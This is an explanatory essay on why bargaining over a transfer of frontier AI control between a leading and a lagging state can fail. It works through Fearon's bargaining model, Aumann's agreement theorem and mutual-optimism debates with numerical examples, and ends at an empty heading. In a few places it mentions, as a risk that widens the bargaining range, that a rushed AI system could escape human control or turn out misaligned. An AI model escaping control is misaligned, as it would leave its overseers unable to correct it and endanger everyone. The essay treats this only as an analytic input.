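# Disagreement over how decisive an AI lead is, and how it can block a handoff of control

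## What a handoff of AI control is and why bargaining over one can fail

A handoff is a transfer of control over frontier AI, the most capable systems anyone has built, from the actor that leads in building them to another body, such as a state or an international organisation. Those who favour a handoff usually argue that without one, rivals would race each other and skimp on safety, or the winner would be accountable to nobody. But a leader has little reason to give up control for nothing, so a handoff would probably be a bargain in which the leader receives votes, revenue or security guarantees in return.

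Such a bargain can fail even when both sides would gain from it. If the leader is convinced that its lead will end in lasting dominance, but its rival expects the lead to fade within a year or two, the leader will ask for a lot and the rival will offer little. Each side also keeps secrets about its own systems and gets better terms if the other overestimates its strength. They can end up with no deal and a race that neither wanted.

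### Who hands over what

The two main kinds of handoff are from a laboratory to its own government and from a state to an international body that includes its rivals. A government can pass a law or seize a data centre, so a laboratory that refuses a deal may be forced to hand over control anyway. No higher authority can force a state in that way, so the bargain between states is harder, and the worked examples below use it. The two parties in these examples are the leader, which has the most capable AI, and the laggard, a rival that has less capable AI.

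"Control" of AI includes control over model weights, computing power, and decisions about training and release, and handing over each has different effects. Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. A leader can hand over a copy and keep one, so handing over the weights alone ends its monopoly but leaves its capability intact. Computing power means the chips and data centres that train and run models. A leader can't keep a copy of a data centre, so it loses command of any it hands over to the new body. If it hands over authority over training and release, the leader keeps its machines and staff but needs permission before it starts a large training run or puts a model on the market.

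In return for handing over control, a state might get extra votes in the new body, a share of the revenue from the models, or a guarantee that the other members will defend it. A laboratory might prefer money, protection from lawsuits, or a contract to keep running the systems it built. To compare these, the examples use a single scale on which the whole prize, control over frontier AI and what follows from it, counts as 100. The transfer terms are the share the leader receives for handing over control.

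### Fearon's puzzle

The standard way to think about failed bargains between states comes from the study of war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that wars keep happening even though they harm both sides. Whatever the outcome of a war, both sides would have done better to agree on that outcome beforehand and avoid the fighting, so it isn't enough to say that each side expected to gain. The lack of a world government to stop them explains why states can fight, but not why they would choose such a destructive way of settling things over a less destructive one.

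In Fearon's example, two parties have $100 to divide. If they cannot agree, each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning all of it. Fighting is therefore worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, less $20). Many splits give both more than $30, and both would prefer any of these to fighting. In general, if one side would win with probability *p*, and the two sides' costs are *c*₁ and *c*₂ as fractions of the prize, then both prefer any settlement that gives the first side a share between *p* − *c*₁ and *p* + *c*₂ to a fight. As long as fighting costs something, such settlements exist, so a failure to settle needs explaining.

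The same arithmetic applies to a handoff if "no deal" replaces war. Even without fighting, failing to reach a deal can leave both sides spending enormous sums on training, skipping safety tests for lack of time, and increasingly tempted to sabotage each other's data centres.

Decisiveness is the probability that the present lead ends in lasting dominance if the two sides make no deal. Suppose both sides put it at 0.7, and each would lose 10 without a deal. The leader then expects 60 from holding out (70 minus 10). This is its walk-away value, and it will refuse any terms worth less. The laggard expects 20 (30 minus 10), so it can concede up to 80 of the total 100. Any deal that gives the leader between 60 and 80 leaves both sides better off than no deal, and this set of terms is the bargaining range.

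The table varies the numbers while the two sides go on agreeing about them.

| Decisiveness, as both sides see it | Cost of no deal to each | Leader accepts at least | Laggard concedes up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 40 | 60 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 60 | 80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 80 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 25 | 45 | 95 |

A more decisive lead moves the bargaining range upward without changing its width, which always equals the sum of the two sides' costs if bargaining fails. A strong leader therefore has to be offered more than a weak one, but a deal is no harder to reach as long as everyone agrees on how strong the leader is. If their estimates differ, the range can shrink or vanish.

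The example crudely assumes that the winner takes everything, so the laggard ends up with the whole prize with probability 0.3. A lead that fades might just as well leave the two as equals. If they would then share the prize evenly, the leader expects 85 before costs and the laggard expects 15. The range shifts to 75 to 95 but is still 20 wide.

In Fearon's model, the costs of conflict are relative to what is at stake, so a war over something trivial counts as very costly even if it does little damage. If lasting dominance is enormously valuable, the money spent on a race is tiny by comparison, and the range of deals that both sides prefer to racing is very narrow. A cost that grows with the prize, such as a serious chance that a rushed system escapes everyone's control, could widen that range. Two governments that both feared this would have a lot of room to bargain, but if both dismissed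 it they would have very little, even if they agreed about who was ahead.

Fearon also assumes that the parties don't like to gamble and that the prize can be divided. He compares a leader who would rather risk everything than settle for a share to a compulsive gambler, and doubts that many heads of state are like this, since most want to keep the territory and power they have. It is less obvious that the founder of an AI company would be as cautious. He also thinks most disputes are easier to divide than they seem, because states can pay each other or link one issue to another. His examples include the Louisiana Purchase and Mafia dons who shared out construction contracts by lottery. By that standard, a handoff looks easy to divide, because votes, revenue and computing power can all be split.

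### Private information and broken promises

Fearon finds two convincing explanations for why two sensible parties might fail to reach a deal even when acceptable terms exist. He allows a third in principle, that the prize truly cannot be divided, but finds it less convincing.

The most important explanation for disagreement over a lead is private information combined with incentives to misrepresent it. Private information here means facts that one side knows about its own capabilities and the other side does not. This information gap alone would not be enough, because the side that has the information could simply share it. Fearon therefore seeks to explain "whatever it is that prevents its disclosure", and he argues that each side can get a better deal by misstating its position.

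Suppose the leader has an unreleased model that puts the true decisiveness of its lead at 0.9, and it will accept nothing below 80. The laggard has seen only the public models, guesses 0.6, and will concede at most 70, so they cannot agree. The leader can announce that it has a much better model, but a leader without one would make the same claim, so the laggard disregards it. If the laggard could inspect the model, it would concede up to 100, and the two could settle at 90.

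The other explanation is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side could later profit from breaking it and cannot credibly promise not to. In the baseline case, the two sides agree that decisiveness is 0.7, and terms of 70 would suit them both. The leader is to hand over its weights and data centres in the first year, and the new body is to give it votes and revenue over the next twenty years. After the transfer, the leader no longer has its lead to fall back on, so its walk-away value might drop from 60 to 15. The other members can then cut its terms to 20, knowing that it will accept them. Because the leader can foresee this, it refuses to make the transfer.

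Inspecting the basement would have saved the deal with the hidden model, but it wouldn't help here because nobody is wrong about anything. The parties would need some way to bind the new body, or a transfer in stages that always lets the leader hold something back.

Real cases will often mix the two. If a leader promises to delete its copy of the weights, whether the others can rely on that commitment depends on whether they could find a hidden copy. Better information would make the promise easier to enforce.

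In his work on preventive war, Fearon argues that a shift in power does not by itself rule out a deal between a declining state and a rising one, though such shifts are often given as the reason the declining state attacks. The rising state could offer enough concessions, now and later, to make an attack not worthwhile. But it will one day be strong enough to break its promise of later concessions. An AI leader whose advantage keeps growing is in the rising state's position. The growth alone does not rule out a handoff, but it gives the laggard reason to worry about every promise that falls due after the next few models.

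### What goes into decisiveness

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough to allow complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". The advantage is relative to everyone else's position, so no particular level of capability guarantees it. A state whose AI is a year ahead at writing software may still be unable to disarm a rival with nuclear weapons. Whoever has such an advantage may also choose not to use it.

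Decisiveness, as the examples use it, is the probability that today's lead will end in lasting dominance if nobody strikes a deal. The lead may still be far from that point. The probability depends mainly on two inputs. One is the capability gap, which is how far the laggard's AI is behind the leader's now, usually given in months. The other is compounding, the growth of a gap through its own effects, as when better AI speeds up the leader's research and so produces still better AI. Without compounding, a six-month gap can stay the same forever. The laggard reaches in December what the leader had in June, and the leader's advantage is real but hard to turn into lasting dominance. If the gap instead doubles every year, it grows from six months to two years within two years.

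People can be wrong about these inputs in different ways. The gap is a fact about the present that someone could in principle check, though much of the information is private, such as an unreleased model or an undeclared cluster of chips. Compounding is a forecast. Some of the evidence for it is also private, since a laboratory knows how much its own models help its researchers, but there may also be open disagreement, where two honest experts judge the same evidence differently. Fearon attributes this kind of disagreement to the limits of human reasoning and excludes it from his strictly rationalist account. Excluding it seems unwise for a technology with no track record of compounding.

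The split also means that two sides can agree on the total but disagree about the parts. Both may say 0.7, one because it thinks the gap is wide and the other because it thinks the gap is narrow but growing fast. They would sign the same deal today but could draw opposite conclusions from next month's news.

### How far real bargaining has gone

Governments have not got far towards negotiating a handoff of AI control. The nearest thing is a dialogue that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House as saying that the dialogue's purpose is "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The White House said that both leaders had adopted the new name, but *Urgent*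 (2026), a bulletin on the agreement from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, uses "artificial intelligence". The governments also agreed on a channel for alerting each other to incidents. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

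None of this is a negotiation over a handoff, because nobody has offered to transfer anything and the most likely leader has publicly rejected the idea. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that such dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan. Such a refusal is easy to make, and a leader holding out for better terms might say the same. But Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump took the same position in November.

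Both governments had said that the next exchange would come by November. The Chinese state-media commentary account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, suggested that the two sides could settle what counts as a major risk, which incidents each must report and how quickly, and what happens if one of them fails to report. A week before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to share methods for testing models.

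The Shenzhen summit produced a narrower result. Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). It is unclear whether the dialogue itself held a session in November. Five days after the summit, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described it as due that month and mentioned no session or result in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026).

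Meanwhile the United States was working to keep its lead. In the week of the summit, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. In the remarks that AsiaOne carried, Bessent also called the American laboratories' lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models and said that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs the main unresolved issue.

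## How much disagreement a deal can survive

The bargaining range narrows if the leader rates its lead more highly than the laggard does, and a large enough difference closes it.

### The condition for a deal

Call the leader's estimate of decisiveness pL and the laggard's pF (F for follower). Each side works out its walk-away value from its own estimate. The leader refuses anything below 100pL − cL, where cL is its cost if there is no deal. The laggard expects 100(1 − pF) − cF without a deal, so it will concede up to 100pF + cF. A deal is possible only if the leader's minimum is no higher than the laggard's maximum, which means:

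100(pL − pF) ≤ cL + cF

If 100 is at stake and each side would lose 10 without a deal, a deal is possible as long as their estimates of the leader's chance of winning differ by no more than 0.20. If the leader puts its chance at 0.75 and the laggard puts it at 0.6, they can still agree to give the leader anything from 65 to 70. But if the leader puts its chance at 0.85, it wants at least 75, while the laggard still concedes at most 70, so no deal is possible. Fearon gives an extreme case in which two parties dividing $100 are each sure they would win a fight, so each wants at least $80.

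This formula is only an illustration, since nobody has measured these costs for a real handoff. It shows that a deal depends on how far apart the two sides' estimates are, not on how high they are. A leader at 0.3 and a laggard at 0.05 can't settle either, although both think the lead will probably fade. Uncertainty alone doesn't prevent a deal. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein gives many reasons why the winner of a war between humans and AI systems would be hard to predict. But he allows that both sides might find it hard in the same way, and would then agree about the odds.

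The direction of the disagreement also matters, because a deal is easier when the laggard thinks the lead is more decisive than the leader does. If the estimates are swapped, so that the leader's is 0.6 and the laggard's is 0.85, the leader accepts anything above 50 and the laggard concedes up to 95. The range is then 45 wide instead of the usual 20. This could happen if the leader's engineers see their models fail every day while the laggard sees only polished demonstrations.

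A deal is also possible under more disagreement if less depends on whether the lead is decisive. Suppose the two sides would share the prize as equals if the lead faded. A leader who puts the chance that the lead is decisive at 0.85 then wants at least 82.5, and a laggard who puts it at 0.6 concedes up to 90. The same disagreement that blocked the deal before now leaves a range of 7.5 that both would accept, and the largest difference in estimates that still allows a deal doubles to 0.40.

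### A race that could destroy both sides

Now suppose that racing destroys everything with probability q, that a deal removes this danger, and that there are no other costs. The leader's walk-away value is 100(1 − q)pL and the laggard's is 100(1 − q)(1 − pF). A deal exists if the two add up to no more than 100, which gives:

pL − pF ≤ q/(1 − q)

In Goldstein's model, war also destroys a fixed share of whatever the two sides are fighting over. The table applies the condition to the leader at 0.85 and the laggard at 0.6. Like the first version, it is an illustration.

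| Chance that racing destroys everything | Largest difference a deal survives | Leader accepts at least | Laggard concedes up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 76.5 | 64 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | 68 | 68 |
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 59.5 | 72 |

The two sides may also disagree about q, the chance of catastrophe. As long as they agree about decisiveness, this can't close the range, because fear of catastrophe only lowers a side's walk-away value. But it does change the terms. Suppose both put decisiveness at 0.7. If the leader puts q at 0.3 and the laggard puts it at zero, the range runs from 49 to 70. If those estimates are reversed, it runs from 70 to 79. The more frightened side can expect worse terms, so both have a reason to look calm.

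If they disagree about decisiveness as well, the leader's fear matters more. With estimates of 0.85 and 0.6, a leader that puts q at about 0.3 can make a deal even with a laggard that sees no danger. If only the laggard is afraid, it has to put q above 0.6 for a deal to be possible. The leader thinks it has more to lose (85 against the laggard's 40), so the same increase in fear changes its walk-away value more. In this example, someone who wanted a handoff would do better to focus on convincing the leader of the danger.

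All of this assumes that a deal removes the danger. If a third party keeps racing, or the new body builds the same systems in the same hurry, some risk r remains and the largest difference a deal can survive falls to (q − r)/(1 − q). With q at 0.2 and r at 0.1, that is 0.125, and if the deal doesn't reduce the risk at all, it is zero. Fear of catastrophe therefore helps a deal only if the deal stops the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a related result in a model of a race to human-level AI. A player that waits still suffers the full disaster if its rival's system turns out to be misaligned. Waiting makes it no safer, so the point at which it deploys its own system doesn't depend on how bad the disaster would be. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), two states may both race even though both accept that this will probably end in ruin, because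 each is more afraid of being overtaken.

The example also counts defeat and destruction as equally bad. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) makes a similar assumption but calls it unrealistic, since states would probably rather lose to other humans than have AI destroy them. If destruction is as far below defeat as defeat is below victory, a deal with a q of 0.1 can survive a difference of 0.33 instead of 0.11. In the paper's model, where states either cooperate or defect, ranking destruction below defeat could make racing somewhat more tempting, because losing the race would no longer count as the worst outcome.

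### Where the disagreement comes from

Besides private information and open disagreement, Fearon allows that two states may disagree about who would win a war because their leaders are biased, for instance by nationalist feeling.

His example of private information is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew what a decade of reform had done for its own army. If "almost certain" means 0.95, the two estimates differed by 0.45, so the two sides' combined losses from fighting would have had to reach 45% of the prize before any deal was possible.

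Both sides of the debate over whether winning an AI race would bring lasting dominance rely largely on published arguments, so sharing secret information would not obviously settle it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), for example, argues that the winner would not obviously gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that those who favour racing overrate the benefits of winning.

Fearon treats private information as the only fully rational source of disagreement. He follows the economist John Harsanyi, who argued that two rational people with the same information should reach the same probabilities. On that view, if a leader's probability is 0.85 and a laggard's is 0.6, they must have different information, or at least one of them is reasoning badly.

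### Aumann's agreement theorem

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved a consequence of this view. If two people have the same prior, and their current estimates of an event's probability are common knowledge, then those estimates must be equal, even if they have seen quite different evidence. A prior is the probability someone gives to an event before seeing any evidence. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

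The proof starts with the set of situations consistent with the two people's common knowledge. Throughout that set, the first person's estimate is the same whatever private evidence they have, so it must equal the event's probability given the set. The same is true of the second person's estimate. Since the two share a prior, that probability is the same for both, so their estimates are equal.

Aumann illustrates the theorem with a coin whose bias nobody knows. Two people start by treating every possible bias as equally likely, and each tosses the coin once in private. One gets heads and estimates a 2/3 chance of heads on the next toss, while the other gets tails and estimates 1/3. When they tell each other these numbers, each can work out what the other saw, and both move to 1/2. If neither knows how many times the other has tossed the coin, one exchange may not be enough, because an estimate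 of 2/3 could come from one toss or from four. They may have to compare and revise several times, but the theorem implies that their estimates will eventually match.

Two people can know each other's estimates and still disagree. Suppose there are four equally likely cases, and an event happens in cases 1 and 4. Ann can tell only whether the case is one of the first two or one of the last two. Ben can tell only whether it is case 4. If it is case 1, Ann puts the event's probability at 1/2, Ben puts it at 1/3, and each can work out the other's number. The disagreement persists because Ben can't rule out case 3, in which Ann would not know his estimate. But if Ben says "1/3" aloud, both know that case 4 is ruled out. If Ann then repeats "1/2", Ben can rule out case 3, because Ann would have said "zero" in that case, and he moves to 1/2.

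Talking therefore helps, but only if the two people trust each other's answers. A leader and a laggard have good reason not to, since each gets better terms by misstating its estimate. *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) adds that Aumann's proof relies on four assumptions he did not spell out. For example, it must be common knowledge between the two people which prior they share, and that each updates on evidence in the standard way. Rival governments are unlikely to know this much about each other's analysts.

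Aumann himself had doubts about the shared prior. He pointed out that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree "heartily" about probabilities, which might count against assuming one. But he didn't think this was conclusive, because each may suspect the other of a systematic bias.

### Can two rational sides both be optimistic?

The historian Geoffrey Blainey thought that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength. Donald Wittman gave the idea a more rational form in 1979, arguing that both sides can expect to do well because they base their estimates on different sources of information. Political scientists call this explanation mutual optimism. A leader at 0.85 facing a laggard at 0.6 is an example.

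Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argue that mutual optimism can't explain war if both sides are rational and share a prior. In their example, Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. They can then bet on who rolled higher, but only if both agree and each pays a small fee. Alice might think a 4 is good enough. But Bob wouldn't agree to play with less than a 4, so if he agrees, the best Alice can hope for with a 4 is a tie, which still loses her the fee. Neither should therefore play with a 4. Once both know this, the same reasoning rules out playing with a 5 and then a 6, so they never bet.

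Fey and Ramsay prove a general version for wars that both sides must choose over an available settlement and that both can see coming. Under those conditions, an opponent's willingness to fight is bad news, and at least one side should want to settle. The result holds even if leaders sometimes ignore unpleasant information. They compare it to a "hot line" between two countries. If both know they are about to fight, at least one will want to call with an offer the other would accept.

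Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, object that this gives each side the power to impose peace on an opponent that would rather fight. The objection is even stronger for a handoff, because either side can prevent the transfer by refusing to sign.

Their own explanation is that an optimistic side makes a low offer and risks refusal. Suppose the laggard makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. It thinks the leader is equally likely to be strong, with decisiveness at 0.9, or weak, with decisiveness at 0.6. The leader knows which it is, and each side would lose 10 without a deal. A strong leader accepts nothing below 80, but a weak one accepts 50. If the laggard offers 80, it is certain to get a deal and keeps 20. If it offers 50, it keeps 50 when the leader is weak and gets nothing when the leader is strong, for an average of 25. So it offers 50, and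 the deal fails half the time.

This example would have passed the earlier test. The laggard's average estimate is 0.75, only 0.15 below that of a strong leader, so both would prefer terms between 80 and 85 to no deal. The laggard gambles anyway because it might get much more. The disagreement condition shows when a deal is possible, but meeting it doesn't guarantee one. Fearon points out that Blainey's condition isn't even necessary for failure. Two sides can agree exactly about relative strength and still fail to settle if one misjudges how much a fight would harm the other.

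Fey and Ramsay had anticipated this kind of answer. Once the strong leader refuses 50, the laggard knows the leader is strong and would gladly raise its offer, so the deal fails only because the model doesn't allow a second offer. Slantchev and Tarar respond that with three possible strengths instead of two, a refusal can leave the bidder hopeful enough to make another offer that the strongest opponent would turn down. They also find that if the side satisfied with the status quo can always prevent a war by prolonging the talks, it never concedes anything and the talks can go on forever. For a handoff, endless talks are a failure because the race continues in the meantime.

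Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, then studied models in which either side can start a war. They found that war and mutual optimism can each occur without the other. The dispute is partly about the definition of optimism, since Slantchev and Tarar count the bidder as optimistic whenever it is confident enough to make the low offer. Slantchev and Tarar's model is closer to a handoff, because in it one side can end the bargaining by refusing.

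But the dice game also gives a reason to doubt that private information would block a deal for years. If the leader keeps turning down good offers, a rational laggard should start to suspect that the leader's AI is more capable than it had thought. Fearon, in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, accepts that fully rational sides would learn from each other's offers and tend to settle quickly. He finds an exception where neither side can commit to an offer. Accepting terms then reveals that a side might have taken less, and its opponent can reduce the offer. Where neither side has this fear, a disagreement that lasts through years of serious bargaining is probably not due to private information alone.

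### Different priors and what shared facts can do

*Bargaining and the Nature of War* (Smith and Stam, 2004) drops the assumption of a shared prior. In its model, two states bargain while they fight, and they start with different beliefs about which would win a war fought to the end. New disputes are less likely to lead to fighting after a long war than after a short one, as one might expect if long wars bring beliefs closer together.

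Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, object that differing priors explain very little. If the two priors don't come from differences in information, education or experience, it isn't clear what they represent. Fey and Ramsay compare this explanation to saying that nations fight because they like to. They also show that a shared prior allows for more disagreement than Smith and Stam think, and that the same news can even move the beliefs of two rational sides further apart.

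To adapt their example, suppose there are six equally likely scenarios, and the lead is decisive in the first two. The true scenario is 2. The leader can't tell it apart from 5 and 6, and the laggard can't tell it apart from 3 and 5, so both put the chance that the lead is decisive at 1/3. Then public news rules out scenario 6. The leader's estimate rises to 1/2, while the laggard's stays at 1/3. If each side would lose 5 without a deal, they could have settled before the news but not after it.

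Smith and Stam (2006), in *Divergent Beliefs in "Bargaining and the Nature of War"*, defend differing priors as a useful way to study how rational opponents might settle their disagreements during a war. This approach seems more natural for AI than for most wars, because generals can study hundreds of past battles, while nobody has seen an AI lead compound into lasting dominance. Estimates of how decisive a lead is therefore depend heavily on people's initial assumptions.

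Better analysts might not resolve the disagreement. Stefan Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, describes a "prior selection problem" between AI systems that bargain with each other. Many priors are reasonable and there is no rule for picking the right one, so systems that different developers train separately could end up with different priors and fail to reach a deal. Governments could have the same problem if each asked its own AI to estimate how decisive a lead is.

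Shared facts can remove disagreement that comes from private information if both sides believe them and reason from the same prior. They have a weaker and less predictable effect when the priors differ. Suppose the leader puts the probability that the lead is decisive at 0.8, the laggard puts it at 0.5, and both see a result that is twice as likely if the lead is decisive. They move to 0.89 and 0.67, and the difference shrinks from 0.30 to 0.22. If the result is instead twice as likely when the lead is not decisive, they move to 0.67 and 0.33, and the difference grows. With costs of 10 each, a deal can survive a difference of 0.20, so they need stronger evidence to get below that. A result four times as likely if the lead is decisive would leave them 0.14 apart.

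Facts can make a deal possible without removing all of the disagreement. In the earlier example, the leader is at 0.85 and the laggard is at 0.6. If the laggard inspects an unreleased model and moves up to 0.7, terms between 75 and 80 become possible, even though the two still differ by 0.15. But if the laggard had already guessed what the model could do, and doubts that better AI speeds up research much, the inspection leaves it at 0.6 and the deal still fails.

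## Why each side misstates its capabilities

Sharing secret information could bring the two sides closer to a deal, but each may get better terms if the other misjudges its strength.

### A leader that might be bluffing

In the earlier bargain, the laggard makes a single offer to a leader that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If a weak leader's decisiveness is 0.5 instead of 0.6, with a strong leader's still at 0.9 and costs of 10 each, a strong leader accepts nothing below 80 and a weak one accepts nothing below 40.

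| Offer to the leader | Laggard gets if the leader is strong | Laggard gets if the leader is weak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 40 | 0 (the leader refuses) | 60 | 30 |

The laggard again does better on average with the low offer, so the talks fail half the time, even though a deal was possible with either kind of leader. The safe offer of 80 is better only when the laggard thinks the leader is more than two-thirds likely to be strong. At exactly two-thirds, both offers leave the laggard with 20 on average.

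As with the unreleased model described earlier, the laggard would ignore a mere claim of strength, because a weak leader would make the same claim, hoping to raise the offer from 40 to 80. Economists call a claim cheap talk when it takes no effort to make and nobody can check it. In this example the laggard bears the whole loss, because a strong leader that refuses 40 still expects 80 from holding out, while the laggard gets nothing when it could have had 20.

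The laggard has secrets as well. If it convinces the leader that it has a much better model in reserve, the leader might lower its estimate of how decisive its lead is from 0.7 to 0.5, and the least it will accept would fall from 60 to 40. But the leader has just as little reason to believe such a claim.

Cheap talk can still be useful in other situations, such as the one Baliga and Sjöström study in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, where two sides are each deciding whether to arm. A "fairly tough" side wants to do whatever its opponent does, so it mainly wants to learn what that will be. Less tough and very tough sides mainly want the opponent not to arm. Because these sides want different things from talking, their messages can reveal something about them. A strong leader and a weak one, however, both want the highest offer, so their messages about strength reveal nothing. Talk may therefore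 do more to help two rivals slow down together than to help them agree on what the leader should receive for handing over control.

### Whether a better procedure would help

A mediator or several rounds of offers might do better than a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), Fey and Ramsay worked out the conditions under which at least one negotiating procedure can guarantee agreement, given that either side is free to reject the result.

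The revelation principle, a theorem from economics, makes it unnecessary to examine every possible procedure. It implies that any outcome of a procedure, however complicated, could also come from a simple one in which each side reports its secret to a mediator and has nothing to gain by lying. So if no simple procedure of this kind always produces a deal, no other procedure does.

If a mediator got a deal every time, the terms could not depend on what the leader reported about its capabilities, because a weak leader would report whatever earned it the best terms. Weak and strong leaders would therefore get the same terms on average, and those terms would have to satisfy a strong leader. The laggard would have to concede as much to a weak leader as to a strong one, and would agree only if this were at least as good for it as having no deal.

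In the example, the strong leader's price is 80, which leaves the laggard 20. Without a deal the laggard also expects 20, because its average estimate of decisiveness is 0.7 and it would lose 10. A mediator who proposed 80 could just about get both signatures. But if each side would lose 9 instead of 10, the strong leader would need 81. That would leave the laggard 19, when it expects 21 without a deal, and no procedure could then guarantee agreement. When only the leader has a secret, the condition is:

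cL + cF ≥ 100(pS − pA)

Here pS is the decisiveness of the strongest possible leader, pA is the laggard's average estimate, and cL and cF are the two sides' costs, as before. The example just meets the condition, since both sides of the inequality equal 20. Meeting the condition means only that some procedure works, and the take-it-or-leave-it offer still fails half the time with the same numbers.

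Fey and Ramsay point out that a third party could make up a shortfall, and suggest that a superpower or an international organisation might pay. If each side would lose only 5 without a deal, the strong leader would need 85 and the laggard 25. That adds up to 110, so an outsider would have to contribute the 10 missing from the 100 available. This is hard to imagine for a handoff between the two largest powers, since few outsiders could afford a tenth of what control over frontier AI is worth.

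Uncertainty about how much a race would hurt each side is easier to deal with. Suppose both sides agree that decisiveness is 0.7, but neither knows how much the other would suffer from a race. A mediator can propose a 70–30 split in the leader's favor. Without a deal, each side expects the same share minus the harm it would suffer from racing, so both should accept, and neither has to reveal anything. Fey and Ramsay compare Britain's uncertainty in the 1930s about how far Hitler would go with that of Egypt and Syria before they attacked Israel in 1973. Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would defend itself, but they didn't know how well its forces would respond to a surprise attack on two fronts.

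Secret strength is harder for a mediator to handle because it changes what both sides can expect. If the leader's chance of winning is 0.9, the laggard's is only 0.1, but if the leader's is 0.5, so is the laggard's. The mediator therefore has no agreed figure to start from. Some fears about AI cause the same difficulty. If the leader has secret evidence that its systems could escape human control, that evidence should worry the laggard too, so it isn't simply a loss that one side bears.

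### Arming in secret

Secrets about strength can arise from choices states make before they bargain. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) models two states that start with no secrets and then decide how much to invest in their armed forces before bargaining. Each has reason to keep the other guessing about its exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) summarises a related model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, in which states that others think are weak tend to arm in private to get better terms. In an AI race, that description fits a laggard with a hidden project at least as well as it fits the leader.

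Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019), in *Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization*, show how the guessing works when only one side can arm in secret. To apply their model to the example, suppose the leader starts weak but can secretly spend 10 on a training run that raises decisiveness from 0.5 to 0.9. The laggard then makes its single offer without knowing whether the leader did the training run.

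If the laggard were sure that the leader had trained the new model, it would offer 80. The leader could then skip the training, keep the 10 that training uses up, and still collect 80. If the laggard were sure that the leader had not trained it, it would offer 40. The leader could then train in secret, refuse the offer and end up 30 better off. The laggard therefore can't be sure either way, and both sides have to be unpredictable. The leader trains with probability 2/3, which makes offers of 40 and 80 equally good for the laggard. The laggard offers 40 a quarter of the time, which makes training and not training equally good for the leader. The deal fails when the leader has trained and the laggard offers 40, which happens one time in six.

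In this model, a higher price for secret training makes the deal more likely to fail, up to a point. The training is worthwhile only when the laggard makes a low offer, so the more it costs, the more common low offers must be for the leader to attempt it. At a price of 20, the deal fails one time in three. Above 40, secret training is never worthwhile, so the laggard can safely offer 40 and the deal always succeeds. Export controls that make computing power somewhat more expensive could therefore make a bargain harder to reach, while controls strict enough to rule out secret training could make it easier.

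An AI laboratory can leave its rivals unsure of its capabilities without planning to deceive them. It trains new models all the time and chooses when to announce them, so for months at a time its rivals negotiate with it, or at least react to it, when they can only guess its real strength.

### Reasons to exaggerate

Laboratories want to look capable to investors, customers and anyone they might bargain with, and they choose which benchmark results to publish. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious security flaws in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive later called the presentation "fear-based marketing" (Ding, 2026, *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*). Because even a true warning can serve as advertising, it is hard for a rival to know how much to infer from it.

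A company's claims about its AI can affect bargaining between states, because foreign governments may count the company's capabilities as part of its country's power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) cites research finding that Chinese military researchers who wrote about AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, consistently connected the company's capabilities with American state power. A claim meant to impress investors might therefore raise Beijing's estimate of the American lead.

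States also exaggerate their strength to discourage attacks. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, by Delaney, gives the example of the Soviet Union, which is said to have had the same fighter planes fly over a military parade, circle back out of sight and fly over again, so that foreign observers would overcount them. A laggard could similarly announce small variations on one model as a series of new models.

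### Reasons to hide

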